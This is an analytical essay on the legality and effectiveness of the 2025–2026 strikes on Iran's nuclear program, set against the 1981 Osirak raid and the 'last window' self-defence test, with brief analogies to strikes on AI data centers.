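Airstrikes are less likely to have a lasting effect on Iran than on Iraq in 1981, because Iran already knew how to enrich uranium and its program was spread across more sites. Years before the strikes on Iran, Fuhrmann listed six facilities that an attacker would probably have to destroy to curtail the program significantly. In 2012, Ramberg expected that an attacker would have to send in inspectors afterwards or be ready to bomb again, perhaps several times.

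## How much time did the strikes on Iran buy?

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, just over eight months later. Estimates of how far the 2025 strikes set back Iran's nuclear program range from a few months to several years. They differ partly because some officials estimated how long Iran would need to rebuild its plants, and others estimated how long it would need to make a bomb. Inspectors have not been back to the bombed sites, so nobody outside Iran can check either kind of estimate.

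### The attack of June 2025

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's Board of Governors found that Iran had failed to comply with its inspection agreement. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan and agreed to let inspectors see it. The inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*, but Israel began bombing that day. Oman had mediated five rounds of talks between American and Iranian negotiators since April and had announced a sixth for 15 June in Muscat, which never took place.

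The United States joined the Israeli attacks on 22 June, and the Israeli attacks lasted until 24 June, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). American forces hit Fordow and Natanz, which housed Iran's working enrichment plants, and Isfahan, where Iran converted uranium into the gas used in centrifuges and stored enriched uranium in tunnels. The IAEA judged that the attacks affected seven facilities that had held nuclear material, as well as an unfinished reactor at Khondab. Thirteen other declared facilities were unaffected.

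Iran had some time to prepare. The Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* reports that when the bombing started, Iran told the IAEA that "special measures" to protect its uranium and machinery were already in place, and promised to explain them later.

### Between the wars

The IAEA stopped its inspections when the bombing started, and by the end of June it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors. On 2 July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Inspectors returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant in late August. On 9 September, Iran and the IAEA signed an agreement in Cairo on procedures for inspecting every declared site, including the bombed ones.

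The Cairo agreement lasted ten weeks. European governments brought back UN sanctions at the end of September, after Iran had failed to enter direct talks with the United States or account for its uranium, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. Iran declared the agreement dead on 20 November. By late February 2026, inspectors had visited none of the bombed facilities and all the undamaged ones except a power plant in the early stages of construction.

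By then American and Iranian negotiators were talking again. They met indirectly in Geneva on 17 and 26 February, and Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, advised them on verification. The 26 February meeting was the third round Oman had mediated that year and ended without a deal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). The two sides could not agree on verification or on what would happen to Iran's highly enriched uranium.

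On 27 February, the IAEA described the negotiations as ongoing and announced technical discussions in Vienna for the week beginning Monday 2 March. The United States and Israel attacked on Saturday 28 February. In both years, the attacks came within days of a planned meeting. This makes it harder to claim that the attackers had exhausted peaceful means, though the talks might still have failed. In a statement to the IAEA's board on 2 March, Grossi spoke of "a deep sense of frustration that a diplomatic path was not found" (IAEA, 2026).

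### The war of 2026

The second war did much less visible damage to the nuclear program than the first. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) relies mainly on commercial satellite images and Iran's reports. The images showed damage to the entrance buildings of an enrichment plant at Natanz on 3 March, and later to other buildings there that had no nuclear role. They also showed severe damage to the heavy water plant at Khondab, which Iran said was attacked on 27 March. Iran reported four attacks on the Bushehr site, and the IAEA saw damage to a structure about 350 metres from the reactor.

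The heaviest fighting died down in April. In June the two governments signed a preliminary deal to end the conflict and began negotiating a permanent one, according to Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026). Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, says fighting resumed fifteen days after that ceasefire. American strikes continued in July, when US intelligence analysts judged them unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026).

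By late November the talks had stalled over the same uranium that had divided negotiators in Geneva. Republic World's *‘Risk of Renewed Conflict’: US-Iran Nuclear Talks Stall Over Uranium Enrichment Dispute* reports that Washington wanted written guarantees that Iran would get rid of its stockpile and never resume enrichment. Araghchi asked what use an agreement would be if war resumed two months later.

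### Estimates of the 2025 delay

The first estimate to become public came from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence arm. It put the setback at only a few months, according to two people familiar with it cited by Price and Jalonick (2025) in *New U.S. intelligence report suggests Iran’s nuclear program only set back*. The White House called the estimate "flat-out wrong", and other officials soon gave much longer estimates.

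| Who | When | Estimate | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIA | 23 June 2025 | under six months | setback to the whole program |
| Eyal Zamir, Israeli chief of staff | 25 June 2025 | years | setback to the whole program |
| John Ratcliffe, CIA director | late June 2025 | years | time to rebuild several key facilities |
| Tulsi Gabbard, director of national intelligence | late June 2025 | years | time to rebuild the three sites |
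| Rafael Grossi, IAEA | late June 2025 | months | time to restart some enrichment |
| Sean Parnell, Pentagon spokesman | 2 July 2025 | one to two years, probably closer to two | setback to the whole program |
| US intelligence agencies | summer 2025 | nine months to a year, up from three to six months | time to make a bomb |

The DIA had very little evidence to work with. It wrote its report within 24 hours of the American strikes, with low confidence and without coordinating with other agencies, according to Just Security's *Intelligence Implications of the Shifting Iran Strike Narrative*. The Washington Examiner's *US strikes only set Iranian nuclear program back by months, intelligence suggests* noted that the estimate drew on a damage assessment by US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region. The analysts believed that the bombs had sealed the entrances to two sites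 without collapsing the underground buildings, that Iran had moved at least some of its enriched uranium beforehand, and that most of its centrifuges had survived.

Ratcliffe and Gabbard both cited new intelligence, in Ratcliffe's case from a "historically reliable" source, but neither named a date by which Iran could have a weapon. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth relied on CIA, Israeli and international reports when he said on 26 June that the program had lost years. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, appeared with him but left the damage assessment to the intelligence agencies. Parnell's later figure came from internal assessments that the Pentagon has not published.

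Just Security points out that the CIA's account may be consistent with the DIA's. Iran could need years to rebuild Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan but only months to make a bomb, because it would not have to rebuild all three first. Grossi told CBS News that Iran could have a few cascades, which are linked groups of centrifuges, enriching uranium again within months. A few cascades would not restore the industry Iran had before June, but they could be enough to finish enriching the uranium it already had.

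The last row of the table measures delay best because it compares the same quantity before and after the attack. It comes from a Reuters report of May 2026, which Mint's *US intelligence finds Iran’s nuclear weapon development timeline unchanged even after months* summarises. If three months became nine and six became twelve, the strikes added about six months, which is close to the DIA's hurried first estimate and well short of "years".

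These estimates, including the six-month one, describe how long Iran would need to build a bomb once it decided to. American agencies and the IAEA both say Iran halted its organised weapons program in 2003, and Gabbard testified in March 2025 that it was not building a bomb. If she was right, there was no expected date for an Iranian bomb that the strikes could push back. They lengthened the time Iran would need if it did decide to build one, and may have made that decision more likely, as the Osirak raid probably did in Iraq.

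### Centrifuges, uranium and know-how

The case for a long delay rests on the centrifuges. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, concluded from IAEA reports that the strikes had knocked out nearly 22,000 of them. According to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025), the institute saw "no identifiable route" to weapon-grade uranium at the bombed plants. The DIA believed that most centrifuges had survived, but the institute is probably right. It had eleven more weeks of evidence, and Grossi had already said on 26 June that Fordow's centrifuges were "no longer operational". Centrifuges spin so fast that a shock or a power failure can wreck them even if the hall around them stays standing.

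But Iran may have other centrifuges. Inspectors lost access to the workshops that make and assemble them in February 2021, more than four years before the first bombs, so nobody outside Iran knows how many are in storage. Some Israeli officials think Iran also has small secret enrichment plants. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*, published five months after the June war, lists Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near Natanz, as a possible place to rebuild. The institute had seen continuing activity there, but that doesn't prove the site has centrifuges.

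The enriched uranium suggests a much shorter delay. The IAEA estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. Enriching natural uranium to 60 per cent takes nearly all the work needed to reach 90 per cent, so Iran could enrich this stock to 90 per cent with far fewer centrifuges than it lost. The stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, and the IAEA's benchmark for one bomb is 25 kg, which is why Grossi speaks of material for about ten. He has added that this does not mean Iran has a weapon.

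Bombing an enrichment plant does nothing to enriched uranium that has already left it. The IAEA believes that about half of Iran's uranium enriched to 60 per cent was in the tunnels at Isfahan, according to Mint. Satellite images from the weeks before the second war showed regular vehicle traffic at the tunnel entrance. The vehicles could have been moving uranium or clearing rubble, and the agency could not tell which without visiting the site.

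Strikes on an AI program would have a similar limitation. The program's chips sit in large buildings, as centrifuges do, but copies of its model weights can be stored elsewhere.

Bombing also leaves most of a country's knowledge intact. Just Security notes that even killing nuclear scientists does not remove what Iran has already learned about making a weapon. Nobody has estimated this effect in months, but it limits every estimate based on damage to buildings.

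### What inspectors can no longer see

Before June 2025, IAEA inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost every day, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Under the agency's guidelines, they should check highly enriched uranium once a month, but they have not checked Iran's since the first attack. After the second attack, they also lost access to the undamaged sites, apart from Bushehr, which they visited in June and September 2026.

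In its report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA again said that it could not verify the location or condition of the 440.9 kg, or of another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium. It lacked the evidence to conclude that Iran had kept this material in peaceful use, but it has not said that Iran diverted any of it. In June 2026, Grossi described a "widespread impression" that the highly enriched stock was still where it had been a year earlier. On 18 November he said the agency did not know where Iran's nuclear material was or what had happened to it, according to *غروسي*, an Arabic-language report in Asharq Al-Awsat.

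Iran's conditions for letting inspectors back have become harder to meet. In Cairo in 2025, it raised practical worries about the bombed sites, such as safety and contamination. A year later, Grossi said, it wanted a wider political agreement first. A deputy foreign minister suggested that the agency wanted to see the damage to measure how well American weapons had worked. On 29 November, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the IAEA could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

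None of this slows Iran down, but it would give other governments less warning if Iran decided to build a bomb, which is the drawback Jeffrey Lewis saw in trading an inspected Iraqi reactor for a secret enrichment program. It also makes the delay impossible to measure properly. No US estimate of the time to a bomb has become public since the Reuters report of May 2026, and the IAEA's reports have never given one. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) could report little more in August than that experts thought the key sites were badly damaged and that Iran might still have material for up to ten bombs.

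### Why the war resumed within nine months

American estimates do not support the simplest explanation, that the first delay was short and had nearly run out. Reuters reported in May 2026 that the estimated time Iran would need to build a bomb had not changed since the previous summer. If Iran had spent those months rushing to rebuild, the estimate should have shrunk, unless the new strikes had undone its progress. Neither the IAEA nor the US government has published evidence that Iran was rushing to rebuild, though the IAEA saw activity at Natanz and Fordow that it could not explain.

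The same report implies that two months of renewed war added no measurable delay. One reason is that most American attacks in 2026 were not aimed at nuclear facilities. According to Israel National News' *US report*, Israel hit some of those facilities, while the American-led effort concentrated on conventional forces and industry. White House spokeswoman Olivia Wales said the 2025 operation had "obliterated Iran's nuclear facilities" and the 2026 one had built on this by destroying much of the defence industry that shielded Iran's pursuit of a weapon. Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that the loss of air defences made Iran less likely to rush to build a bomb.

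These statements are good evidence that the aims had widened. The 2025 strikes were meant to destroy nuclear plants, and by 2026 the United States was also trying to take away Iran's means of protecting any plants it might rebuild. That could delay Iran longer than bombing enrichment halls, because Iran would know it could not defend new ones. It also requires a much larger war, and by May it had not changed the intelligence agencies' estimate.

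Trump has insisted that the purpose of the war was to prevent an Iranian bomb, yet he had said in 2025 that the nuclear program was obliterated, and his own agencies did not think Iran had come any closer to a bomb since. Some critics will conclude that the program was never the real reason for the war, but these facts do not prove that. A government could sincerely fear 440.9 kg of uranium that nobody could find, especially with no inspectors on the ground. However, the first attack had driven the inspectors out and the second did not recover the uranium, which weakens this defence. Some American officials have considered sending ground troops to seize or destroy it.

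## Can a strike be a last resort while the weapon is still being built?

Five days after Israel bombed Osirak, its ambassador to the United Nations, Yehuda Blum, told the Security Council that his government had run out of other options. Even by Israel's account, Iraq was still several years from having a bomb. Israel said it acted so early because it would soon be unable to bomb the reactor safely. It gave a similar reason for attacking Iran in June 2025. Some lawyers defend this "last window of opportunity" argument as part of the law of self-defence, but most governments reject it. A government that wants to bomb an unfinished program has little else to rely on, because the other main readings of Article 51 require an attack to be under way or close.

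### The Security Council debate of June 1981

According to the record of the UN Security Council's *2280th Meeting* (1981), Blum said that Osirak would have started running within weeks, by the beginning of September at the latest, and that Iraq might then have been able to make nuclear weapons by the mid-1980s. He argued that attacking the reactor once it was running would have covered Baghdad in radioactive fallout and seriously harmed tens of thousands of people, possibly hundreds of thousands. He gave no source for these figures. He added that Israel had left two smaller reactors in Iraq alone because they were already operating.

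The September deadline explains why Israel struck in June. But it was a deadline for bombing the reactor without releasing much radiation, and any Iraqi nuclear attack was still years away. Peaceful means would also have remained after September, since Iraq would still have depended on French fuel and staff once the reactor started.

Blum argued that diplomacy had failed. He said Israel had urged European governments to stop helping Iraq, asked friendly states to press those governments, and raised the matter in the UN General Assembly. Other governments in the Middle East had also complained to Iraq's suppliers. Israel's record of prior complaint was better than that of the United States in the oil platforms case. But Blum did not claim that Israel had asked the Security Council to act on the reactor before the strike.

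That omission hurt Israel a week later. Blum had quoted a 1952 lecture in which Sir Humphrey Waldock, by 1981 the president of the International Court of Justice, called it "a travesty of the purposes of the Charter" to make a state wait for the first and perhaps fatal blow. At the UN Security Council's *2288th Meeting* (1981), on 19 June, the Iraqi delegate read out the sentences Blum had left out. In them Waldock wrote that states have an "imperative duty" to turn to the UN when a grave menace develops. He allowed force before the first blow only if UN action is obstructed, delayed or inadequate and the attack becomes "manifestly imminent".

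Earlier in the same meeting, Blum had argued that the Caroline incident took place more than a century before Hiroshima, and that its rules would cripple the right of self-defence of a state facing nuclear destruction. He quoted Myres McDougal of Yale, who had written in 1963 that the Charter could not require threatened states to become "sitting ducks". Another delegate had already told the UN Security Council that Israel was relying on a few well-selected commentators whose views were long outdated.

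The Council unanimously adopted Resolution 487 the same day. It strongly condemned the attack as a clear violation of the Charter, told Israel to refrain from any such acts or threats in future, and called on it to place its own nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards. It also recognised Iraq's right to redress. Iraq and several other states had wanted sanctions, and the Iraqi foreign minister blamed the American veto for the lack of them.

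The members agreed that the raid was unlawful but gave different reasons. Mexico's delegate said that a state could not claim self-defence when no armed attack had taken place, and that the Charter had abolished preventive war. Uganda's delegate rejected any right to attack a country on the guess that it "might possibly, at an unforeseen time" put its technology to offensive use. On this view, Israel's diplomatic efforts were irrelevant because it had no right of self-defence.

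The American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, relied on last resort instead. Explaining her vote, she told the UN Security Council that the American judgement rested on "the conviction that Israel failed to exhaust peaceful means". She did not say that an Iraqi attack had to be under way or imminent, so she left open whether the United States would have accepted the raid if diplomacy had clearly failed. Her statement is weak evidence for a rule allowing strikes in that case, since she was also trying to limit the damage to an ally and did not name the peaceful means she had in mind. Mexico's delegate made a similar point as a secondary argument, saying that Israel had "effective multilateral and bilateral recourses" if it really felt threatened.

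The dispute about inspections bore on last resort because inspection was the obvious alternative to bombing. Sigvard Eklund, the head of the IAEA, told the Council that his inspectors had found no material missing, and that the uranium blanket Iraq would need to make plutonium in quantity would be visible to anyone who looked. Blum answered with a memorandum by three French scientists, who had found that routine inspections would take place only three or four times a year, that Iraq would know about them in advance, and that inspectors could examine only what Iraq declared. Israel had an alternative that was likely to be effective if Eklund was right, but may not have had one if the French scientists were, although France could still have cut off the fuel.

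Neither Israel's two long statements nor the speeches at the closing meeting contained an argument about how long the raid would delay Iraq. Blum spoke as if Israel had removed the danger. He came closest to discussing delay in his response to a French nuclear attaché in Washington, who thought Osirak would produce about five kilograms of plutonium a year rather than ten. Blum asked whether anyone seriously believed it made an essential difference if Iraq took a year or a few months longer to produce a bomb. He wanted to dismiss a technical objection, but his reasoning also counts against a strike that delays a program by only a few months, because if those months hardly affect the danger, a government gains little by bombing to get them.

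Some legal scholars later defended the raid. Anthony D'Amato, an American law professor, argued in 1983 that it did not breach Article 2(4), because Iraq lost neither territory nor political independence. His argument does not require the raid to have been a last resort, but it depends on a narrow reading of the ban on force that the International Law Association committee rejected in 2018. In a 1996 book on the raid, the Australian lawyer Timothy McCormack defended it as anticipatory self-defence. That defence has to meet the last-resort condition, which Kirkpatrick thought Israel had failed to meet.

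### How the last window works

Michael Schmitt, an American professor of military law, proposed the best-known version of the last-window test more than twenty years ago. He wrote that a state may strike first during the last possible window before an attack that is "almost certainly going to occur", but only if the other side has "irrevocably committed itself to attack" and the state must act immediately to defend itself in a meaningful way. Schmitt said this standard included exhausting other remedies. The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller traces the test's development in a blog post opposing it, Opinio Juris' *The "Last Window of Opportunity" Test Is Not the Law*.

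That version is less permissive than its name suggests. It doesn't require the attack to be near in time, but it still requires near-certainty that the attack will come. A state irrevocably committed to an attack is far more dangerous than one that is enriching uranium or training a model.

In February 2022, Schmitt applied the test to Russia's invasion of Ukraine and listed three conditions:

- Capability: the other state is able to mount an armed attack.
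- Decision: it has decided to launch one.
- Need to act now: if the threatened state waits, it will lose its opportunity to defend itself effectively.

Schmitt wrote that the strike is preventive and unlawful if any of these is missing. Russia's claim failed because Ukraine had not decided to attack Russia.

Israel's attack on Iran in 2025 did not fit this list, because nobody claimed that Iran already had a nuclear weapon. Schmitt thought it "not unreasonable" to extend the capability condition to a capability that a state would probably acquire soon, especially one it could easily make immune to attack. He reasoned that Iran could quickly assemble a weapon without Israel's knowledge and then store it deep underground. By the time Iran met the original condition, Israel might no longer be able to do anything about it.

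This explains why a state might need to act before the weapon exists, but it does not show that Iran had decided to attack. Gabbard had already testified that Iran was not building a bomb, and Grossi said on 17 June that the IAEA had no proof of a systematic effort to make one. If Iran had not decided to build a weapon, it could hardly have decided to use one. Even if lawyers accept Schmitt's extension, the condition that Iran had decided to attack looks very hard to meet on the public evidence.

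In *Assessing the Legality of Israel's Action Against Iran Under International Law* (2025), which the West Point blog Articles of War published a week into the war, Nicholas Tsagourias of the University of Sheffield argued that the strikes were lawful self-defence. He thought imminence depends on the whole context, not only on time. He cited Iran's record of attacks on Israel through its own forces and its allies, its leaders' calls for Israel's destruction, the scale of a nuclear strike, and Grossi's remark in April 2025 that Iran was months, not years, from a weapon. He thought the right of self-defence would be meaningless if it began only after a nuclear attack, because the country might then be unable to defend itself.

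Tsagourias based his list of factors on two documents that support him less than he suggests. The Chatham House Principles treat the gravity of an attack and the attacker's capability as relevant, but they distinguish between having weapons of mass destruction and having "merely" the material or parts for them. Iran was in the second category. The other document is a set of principles for responding to attacks by non-state actors such as terrorist groups, published in 2012 by Sir Daniel Bethlehem, a former British government lawyer. States often have few peaceful ways to deal with such groups, but the United States was negotiating with Iran's government.

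Tsagourias reported Israel's claim that it had acted as a last resort, but he did not discuss those negotiations. He therefore makes a case for acting early without showing that force was the only option left.

### What Israel and the United States said in 2025

In its letter to the Security Council after the June attack, Israel called the operation a last resort. In the passage that Opinio Juris quotes, it also called the operation the "last window of opportunity" to keep Iran from getting nuclear weapons. In Tsagourias's paraphrase, Israel was acting against imminent Iranian attacks and had its last chance to protect its existence. The difference matters because self-defence is a response to an armed attack, and acquiring a weapon is not an attack. If Israel meant its last chance to stop Iran from getting a bomb, it still had to explain why a nuclear attack would follow.

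In a letter of 17 June, Israel's foreign minister described Iran's nuclear and missile programs as "existential and imminent" threats, according to Lawfare's *Rethinking Immediacy in Israel’s Right of Self-Defense*. The phrase blurs the difference between an imminent threat and an imminent attack. An imminent threat is easier to show, because a program can threaten a country now even if any attack is years away.

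Israel also had an answer to the objection that talks were still under way. On 13 June, its representative told the Council that Iran had obstructed inspectors, drawn up warhead plans and "made false concessions during extended negotiations" (quoted in Völkerrechtsblog's *Striking Iran’s Nuclear Facilities* (2025), an open letter by scholars who condemn the strikes). If Iran was only pretending to negotiate, the talks were no real alternative to force. But the United States, not Israel, was conducting the talks, and it had another round scheduled for 15 June.

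Donald Trump's remarks made this claim of futility harder to defend. After the attack began, he said he had given Iran a 60-day warning and that this was day 61. In the same statement he told Iran to "come to the table to make a deal", so he evidently thought a deal was still possible. He had also chosen the deadline himself. Nothing in Iran's program is known to have changed on the sixty-first day, and a government cannot exhaust peaceful means simply by announcing a date and letting it pass. The scholars who signed the open letter object to the warning on different grounds, as an unlawful threat of force.

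Both governments also wrote to the Security Council under Article 51. According to Lawfare's *Rebutting the Case for Israel’s June 2025 Strikes as Lawful Self-Defense*, their letters reflected a broad idea of necessity, based on a pattern of hostile acts by Iran and the expectation of future threats. A pattern of hostility is good evidence of intent but weaker evidence that force was the only way to prevent the next attack.

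### Four states against 120

Heller's main objection is that the last window is not law because too few governments accept it. Customary law changes when states generally act in a new way and accept it as lawful. Heller and Tsagourias agree that only the United Kingdom, the United States and Australia had claimed a right to strike in the last window when no attack was near in time. Heller adds Israel as a fourth because of its 2025 letter.

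He contrasts them with the 120 members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group founded during the Cold War that now includes about 62 per cent of the world's states. In 2019 its ministers declared that Article 51 "is restrictive and should not be re-written or re-interpreted" and condemned the doctrine of pre-emptive attack.

Heller slightly overstates his case when he writes that 120 states have explicitly called the last-window test unlawful, since the passages he quotes do not name it. The ministers rejected pre-emption in general, and their statement would also rule out force against an imminent attack, on which the International Law Association committee found governments divided. But a government that opposes even anticipatory self-defence can hardly accept a doctrine that lets states strike much earlier, so Heller's position on the last-window test clearly has the support of more states.

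The reaction to the June attack supports the same conclusion. Völkerrechtsblog records that the Non-Aligned Movement condemned it as unprovoked and that the 57-member Organization of Islamic Cooperation called it a flagrant violation of the Charter. The two groups share many members, so their member counts cannot be added together. The open letter carries less weight than these statements because it had fifteen signatories at first, one of whom used to represent Iran at the IAEA.

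Tsagourias anticipated part of Heller's argument, writing that the views of the three states should not be dismissed merely because other governments had not set out their own interpretations of imminence. Heller answers that silence would matter only if it amounted to acceptance, and that most other governments have not been silent. Marko Milanovic and Adil Haque also deny that the last window is existing law. Milanovic did not think the Iran strikes were a difficult case, and compared them with the invasions of Iraq in 2003 and Ukraine in 2022.

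Heller also thinks states should not adopt the test in future, because it has no clear limits. He asks whether "near-term" acquisition means a week, a month or a year, and how well protected a program must be before its owner's actual ability to attack stops mattering. The test could give a weaker air force the right to strike earlier than a stronger one, because the weaker one would sooner lose the ability to destroy a buried target. It is also unclear whether the test covers only nuclear weapons or anything sufficiently destructive, which a government that feared a rival's AI program would need to know.

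Defenders of the test can reply that ordinary imminence is vague too. Heller accepts that it is already hard to apply, but he thinks the problems become much worse once time no longer matters. He also sees a strong case that Article 51 is too restrictive in an age of hypersonic missiles, though he points out that even an absurd rule can still be the law. He would be willing to let states act against attacks that are close in time.

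### Gill's answer on last resort

Terry Gill, the Amsterdam professor, gave the most direct answer on last resort in Articles of War's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025). He wrote that the wide reading would make self-defence almost the same as preventive war. He added that even a wide reading would have to require persuasive evidence that a hostile government that wants weapons of mass destruction could launch a serious attack in the foreseeable future and had taken concrete steps at least to prepare for one. Other options would also have to be unavailable or incapable of preventing the attack.

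Based on the facts public by 23 June 2025, Gill found that Israel and the United States had not met these conditions. Experts disagreed about how close Iran was to a weapon, and there was no public sign that it was preparing a nuclear attack. He was also not persuaded that the attackers had exhausted the alternatives, especially because negotiations were still under way.

Defenders of the strikes have the burden of proving that they were necessary, just as the United States had to prove in the oil platforms case that it was acting in self-defence. So it is not enough to answer, as some defenders do, that critics have not named any other action that would have removed the threat with less harm. And on Ago's comparison, an alternative to a strike that only delays a program would not have to remove the program either.

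Gill also considered whether states have gained a separate right to use force against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. He found no sign of it in the 1981 raid on Osirak or the 2007 raid in Syria. Even the United States considered the Osirak raid unlawful, and the quiet reaction to the Syrian raid does not show that states accepted it as lawful. Most lawyers also treat the ban on force as a peremptory norm, so nearly all states would have to agree to a new exception.

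He did allow that other governments may be prepared to excuse some unlawful force. His possible examples are the American naval quarantine of Cuba in 1962, NATO's bombing over Kosovo in 1999 and perhaps the raid on Syria. In each case, he wrote, there was almost no prospect of a negotiated settlement, and the force did not go beyond what the emergency required. He doubted that the Iran strikes qualified, partly because of the talks and partly because the attackers killed military leaders and scientists and demanded unconditional surrender. So whether a strike was a last resort can affect how governments judge it, even when that cannot make it lawful.

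### The argument from an unfinished war

Israel could also avoid the question of imminence by arguing that it had already been attacked. Iran fired hundreds of missiles and drones at Israel in April and October 2024. In Lawfare, Jeffrey Lovitky argued that these attacks gave Israel a right of self-defence that it still had in June 2025, about eight months after the second barrage. He thinks the timing of a response matters only as part of necessity, because if states lost the right by waiting, they would be pushed to attack before trying diplomacy. Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany also treated the 2025 strikes as part of a continuing conflict.

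Lovitky is right that a rush to respond would work against last resort, but he still has to show that force was necessary in June 2025. He wrote that the strikes were lawful if necessary and proportionate to the continuing threat. He did not examine whether the talks, or anything else short of force, could have dealt with that threat.

The 2024 attacks are also easier to connect to some of Israel's later targets than to others. Iran used missiles and drones, so Israel could fairly easily argue that striking missile factories was necessary to prevent another barrage. But the enrichment plants had played no part in those attacks, and a court that followed the oil platforms judgment would ask how bombing Natanz related to them. The reply to Lovitky in Lawfare similarly argues that the choice of nuclear targets shows the attack was meant to deny Iran a future capability. It also reports Iran's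 position that both barrages were retaliation, the first for an Israeli strike on its consulate annex in Damascus.

Israel made a version of this argument in 1981, when Blum said that Iraq had considered itself at war with Israel since 1948 and had refused even to sign an armistice. Algeria's delegate told the UN Security Council that Germany and its opponents in the Second World War had never signed a peace treaty either, and nobody thought they could still bomb each other. The argument was stronger in 2025, because Iran had attacked Israel directly within the previous year. It still needs some limit, or one exchange of missiles could justify strikes for decades.

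The argument from a continuing war looked stronger in one respect when the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, because the three countries had fought each other only eight months earlier. But Israel had started that fighting. If its attack in June 2025 was unlawful, Iran was entitled to defend itself, and neither Israel nor the United States could treat that defence as an armed attack that justified a second war. The legality of the 2026 strikes therefore depends partly on the legality of those in 2025.

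The case that force was the last resort was weaker than before. American agencies believed that Iran would now need longer to make a bomb than it had before the first strikes, and technical talks were due to begin two days after the attack. Gill's objection about continuing negotiations therefore applies to this attack too. The attackers could answer that the talks had failed to settle what would happen to Iran's enriched uranium, and that nobody could inspect it. Those were good reasons to doubt that a deal was near, but they did not show that a deal could not be reached. Marco Rubio claimed that the loss of air defences made Iran less likely to rush for a bomb, but that benefit would not show that there were no alternatives to war.

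### When the program can come back

A last window is also harder to claim when a strike only delays the program. If the attacker expects that it can bomb the program again after its owner rebuilds it, the first strike does not seem to have been its last chance. If it expects no second chance, the strike has only postponed the attack that the attacker fears. Iran appears to be an example. Israel called June 2025 its last window, but it was bombing Iran again less than nine months later.

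The 2026 strikes do not disprove the claim made in 2025 that Israel was about to lose its chance to strike, because the test concerns what would have happened if Israel had waited. If it had held back in June 2025, Iran might have secretly built a weapon and hidden it in a deep tunnel, and the chance would have been gone for good. Israel may have had a second opportunity only because the first attack wrecked the centrifuges and weakened Iran's defences. But the claim depends heavily on a forecast of what Iran would have done, and the public evidence did not support a forecast that Iran was about to build and hide a bomb.

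An AI program could present a similar problem over a much shorter period. Suppose the only copy of a dangerous new model is in one data center, and engineers will copy its weights to several other sites next week. A strike might destroy the model before then but could not afterward. This resembles Schmitt's example of a capability that its owner can easily make immune to attack. But the owner could train the model again on other chips, and the attacker might get another opportunity before anyone copied the new version. Copying the weights also would not show that the owner had decided to attack anyone.

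A government could answer that it will have later opportunities to strike but that each will be worse than the one before. Blum's warning about fallout over Baghdad was an argument of this kind. Bethlehem's principles give it some support, because one factor they list is whether a state will have other opportunities for effective action that would cause less harm. A later opportunity that would cause more harm is not a good reason to wait. Targets also tend to become harder to hit after an attack. Iraq dispersed and disguised its program after 1981, and inspectors in Iran lost access to the bombed sites in 2025.

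How far this answer succeeds depends on why the later window is worse. If a later strike would kill tens of thousands of civilians, no government could lawfully carry it out, so the earlier window is the last lawful one. If a later strike would only need more aircraft or bigger bombs, the state can still defend itself. Wilmshurst's principle applies only when further delay would leave a state unable to defend itself effectively. Without that limit, a state could treat its best chance to strike as its last, and military planners can nearly always argue that a target is easier to hit today than it will be next year.

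Waiting can also improve a state's position, because it gives negotiators more time and may reveal whether the other government intends to attack. In 1981 a few more months might have shown whether French control of the fuel was working, although bombing the reactor later would have meant accepting a risk of fallout. But if a strike causes inspectors to leave, the attacker will know less when it decides whether to strike again, and it may treat that ignorance as a reason to do so.

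The argument could also justify a new strike each time the program recovers, even if no attack is ever imminent, because the government could again say that every later opportunity will be worse. Ireland's delegate raised this problem in 1981, when he told the UN Security Council that Israel was defending the raid and also claiming a right to do the same again, which he found "deeply worrying".

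## Must a strike be able to stop the danger, or is delay enough?

When Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, some critics objected that bombing could not destroy the nuclear program. Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany, two Israeli law professors, responded during the war in Just Security's *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War* (2025). They accepted that the objection might be a fair criticism of Israel's strategy but denied that it was a legal one, because in their view international law does not make the right of self-defence depend on the defender's chances of success. If it did, they wrote, Poland would have had no right to defend itself in 1939, because Germany was plainly going to win.

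Cohen and Shany also thought it too early to call the operation ineffective, because Israel might already have weakened Iran's missile forces and killed its top commanders. The attack might also delay the nuclear program or make Iran more flexible in its talks with the United States. They did not argue that delay alone would be enough.

One critic they answered was Kelsey Davenport, an arms control specialist. By their account, she had written that the attack was unlikely to work against Iran's nuclear sites and might push Iran towards making a weapon. They noted that she was discussing policy and drew no legal conclusions. If lawyers did use her two predictions, the second would be more damaging to the case for the strike. A state may still benefit from a strike that leaves much of a program standing, but if it expects the strike to bring a hostile bomb closer, the strike makes the attack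 it fears more likely and can hardly be necessary to avert it.

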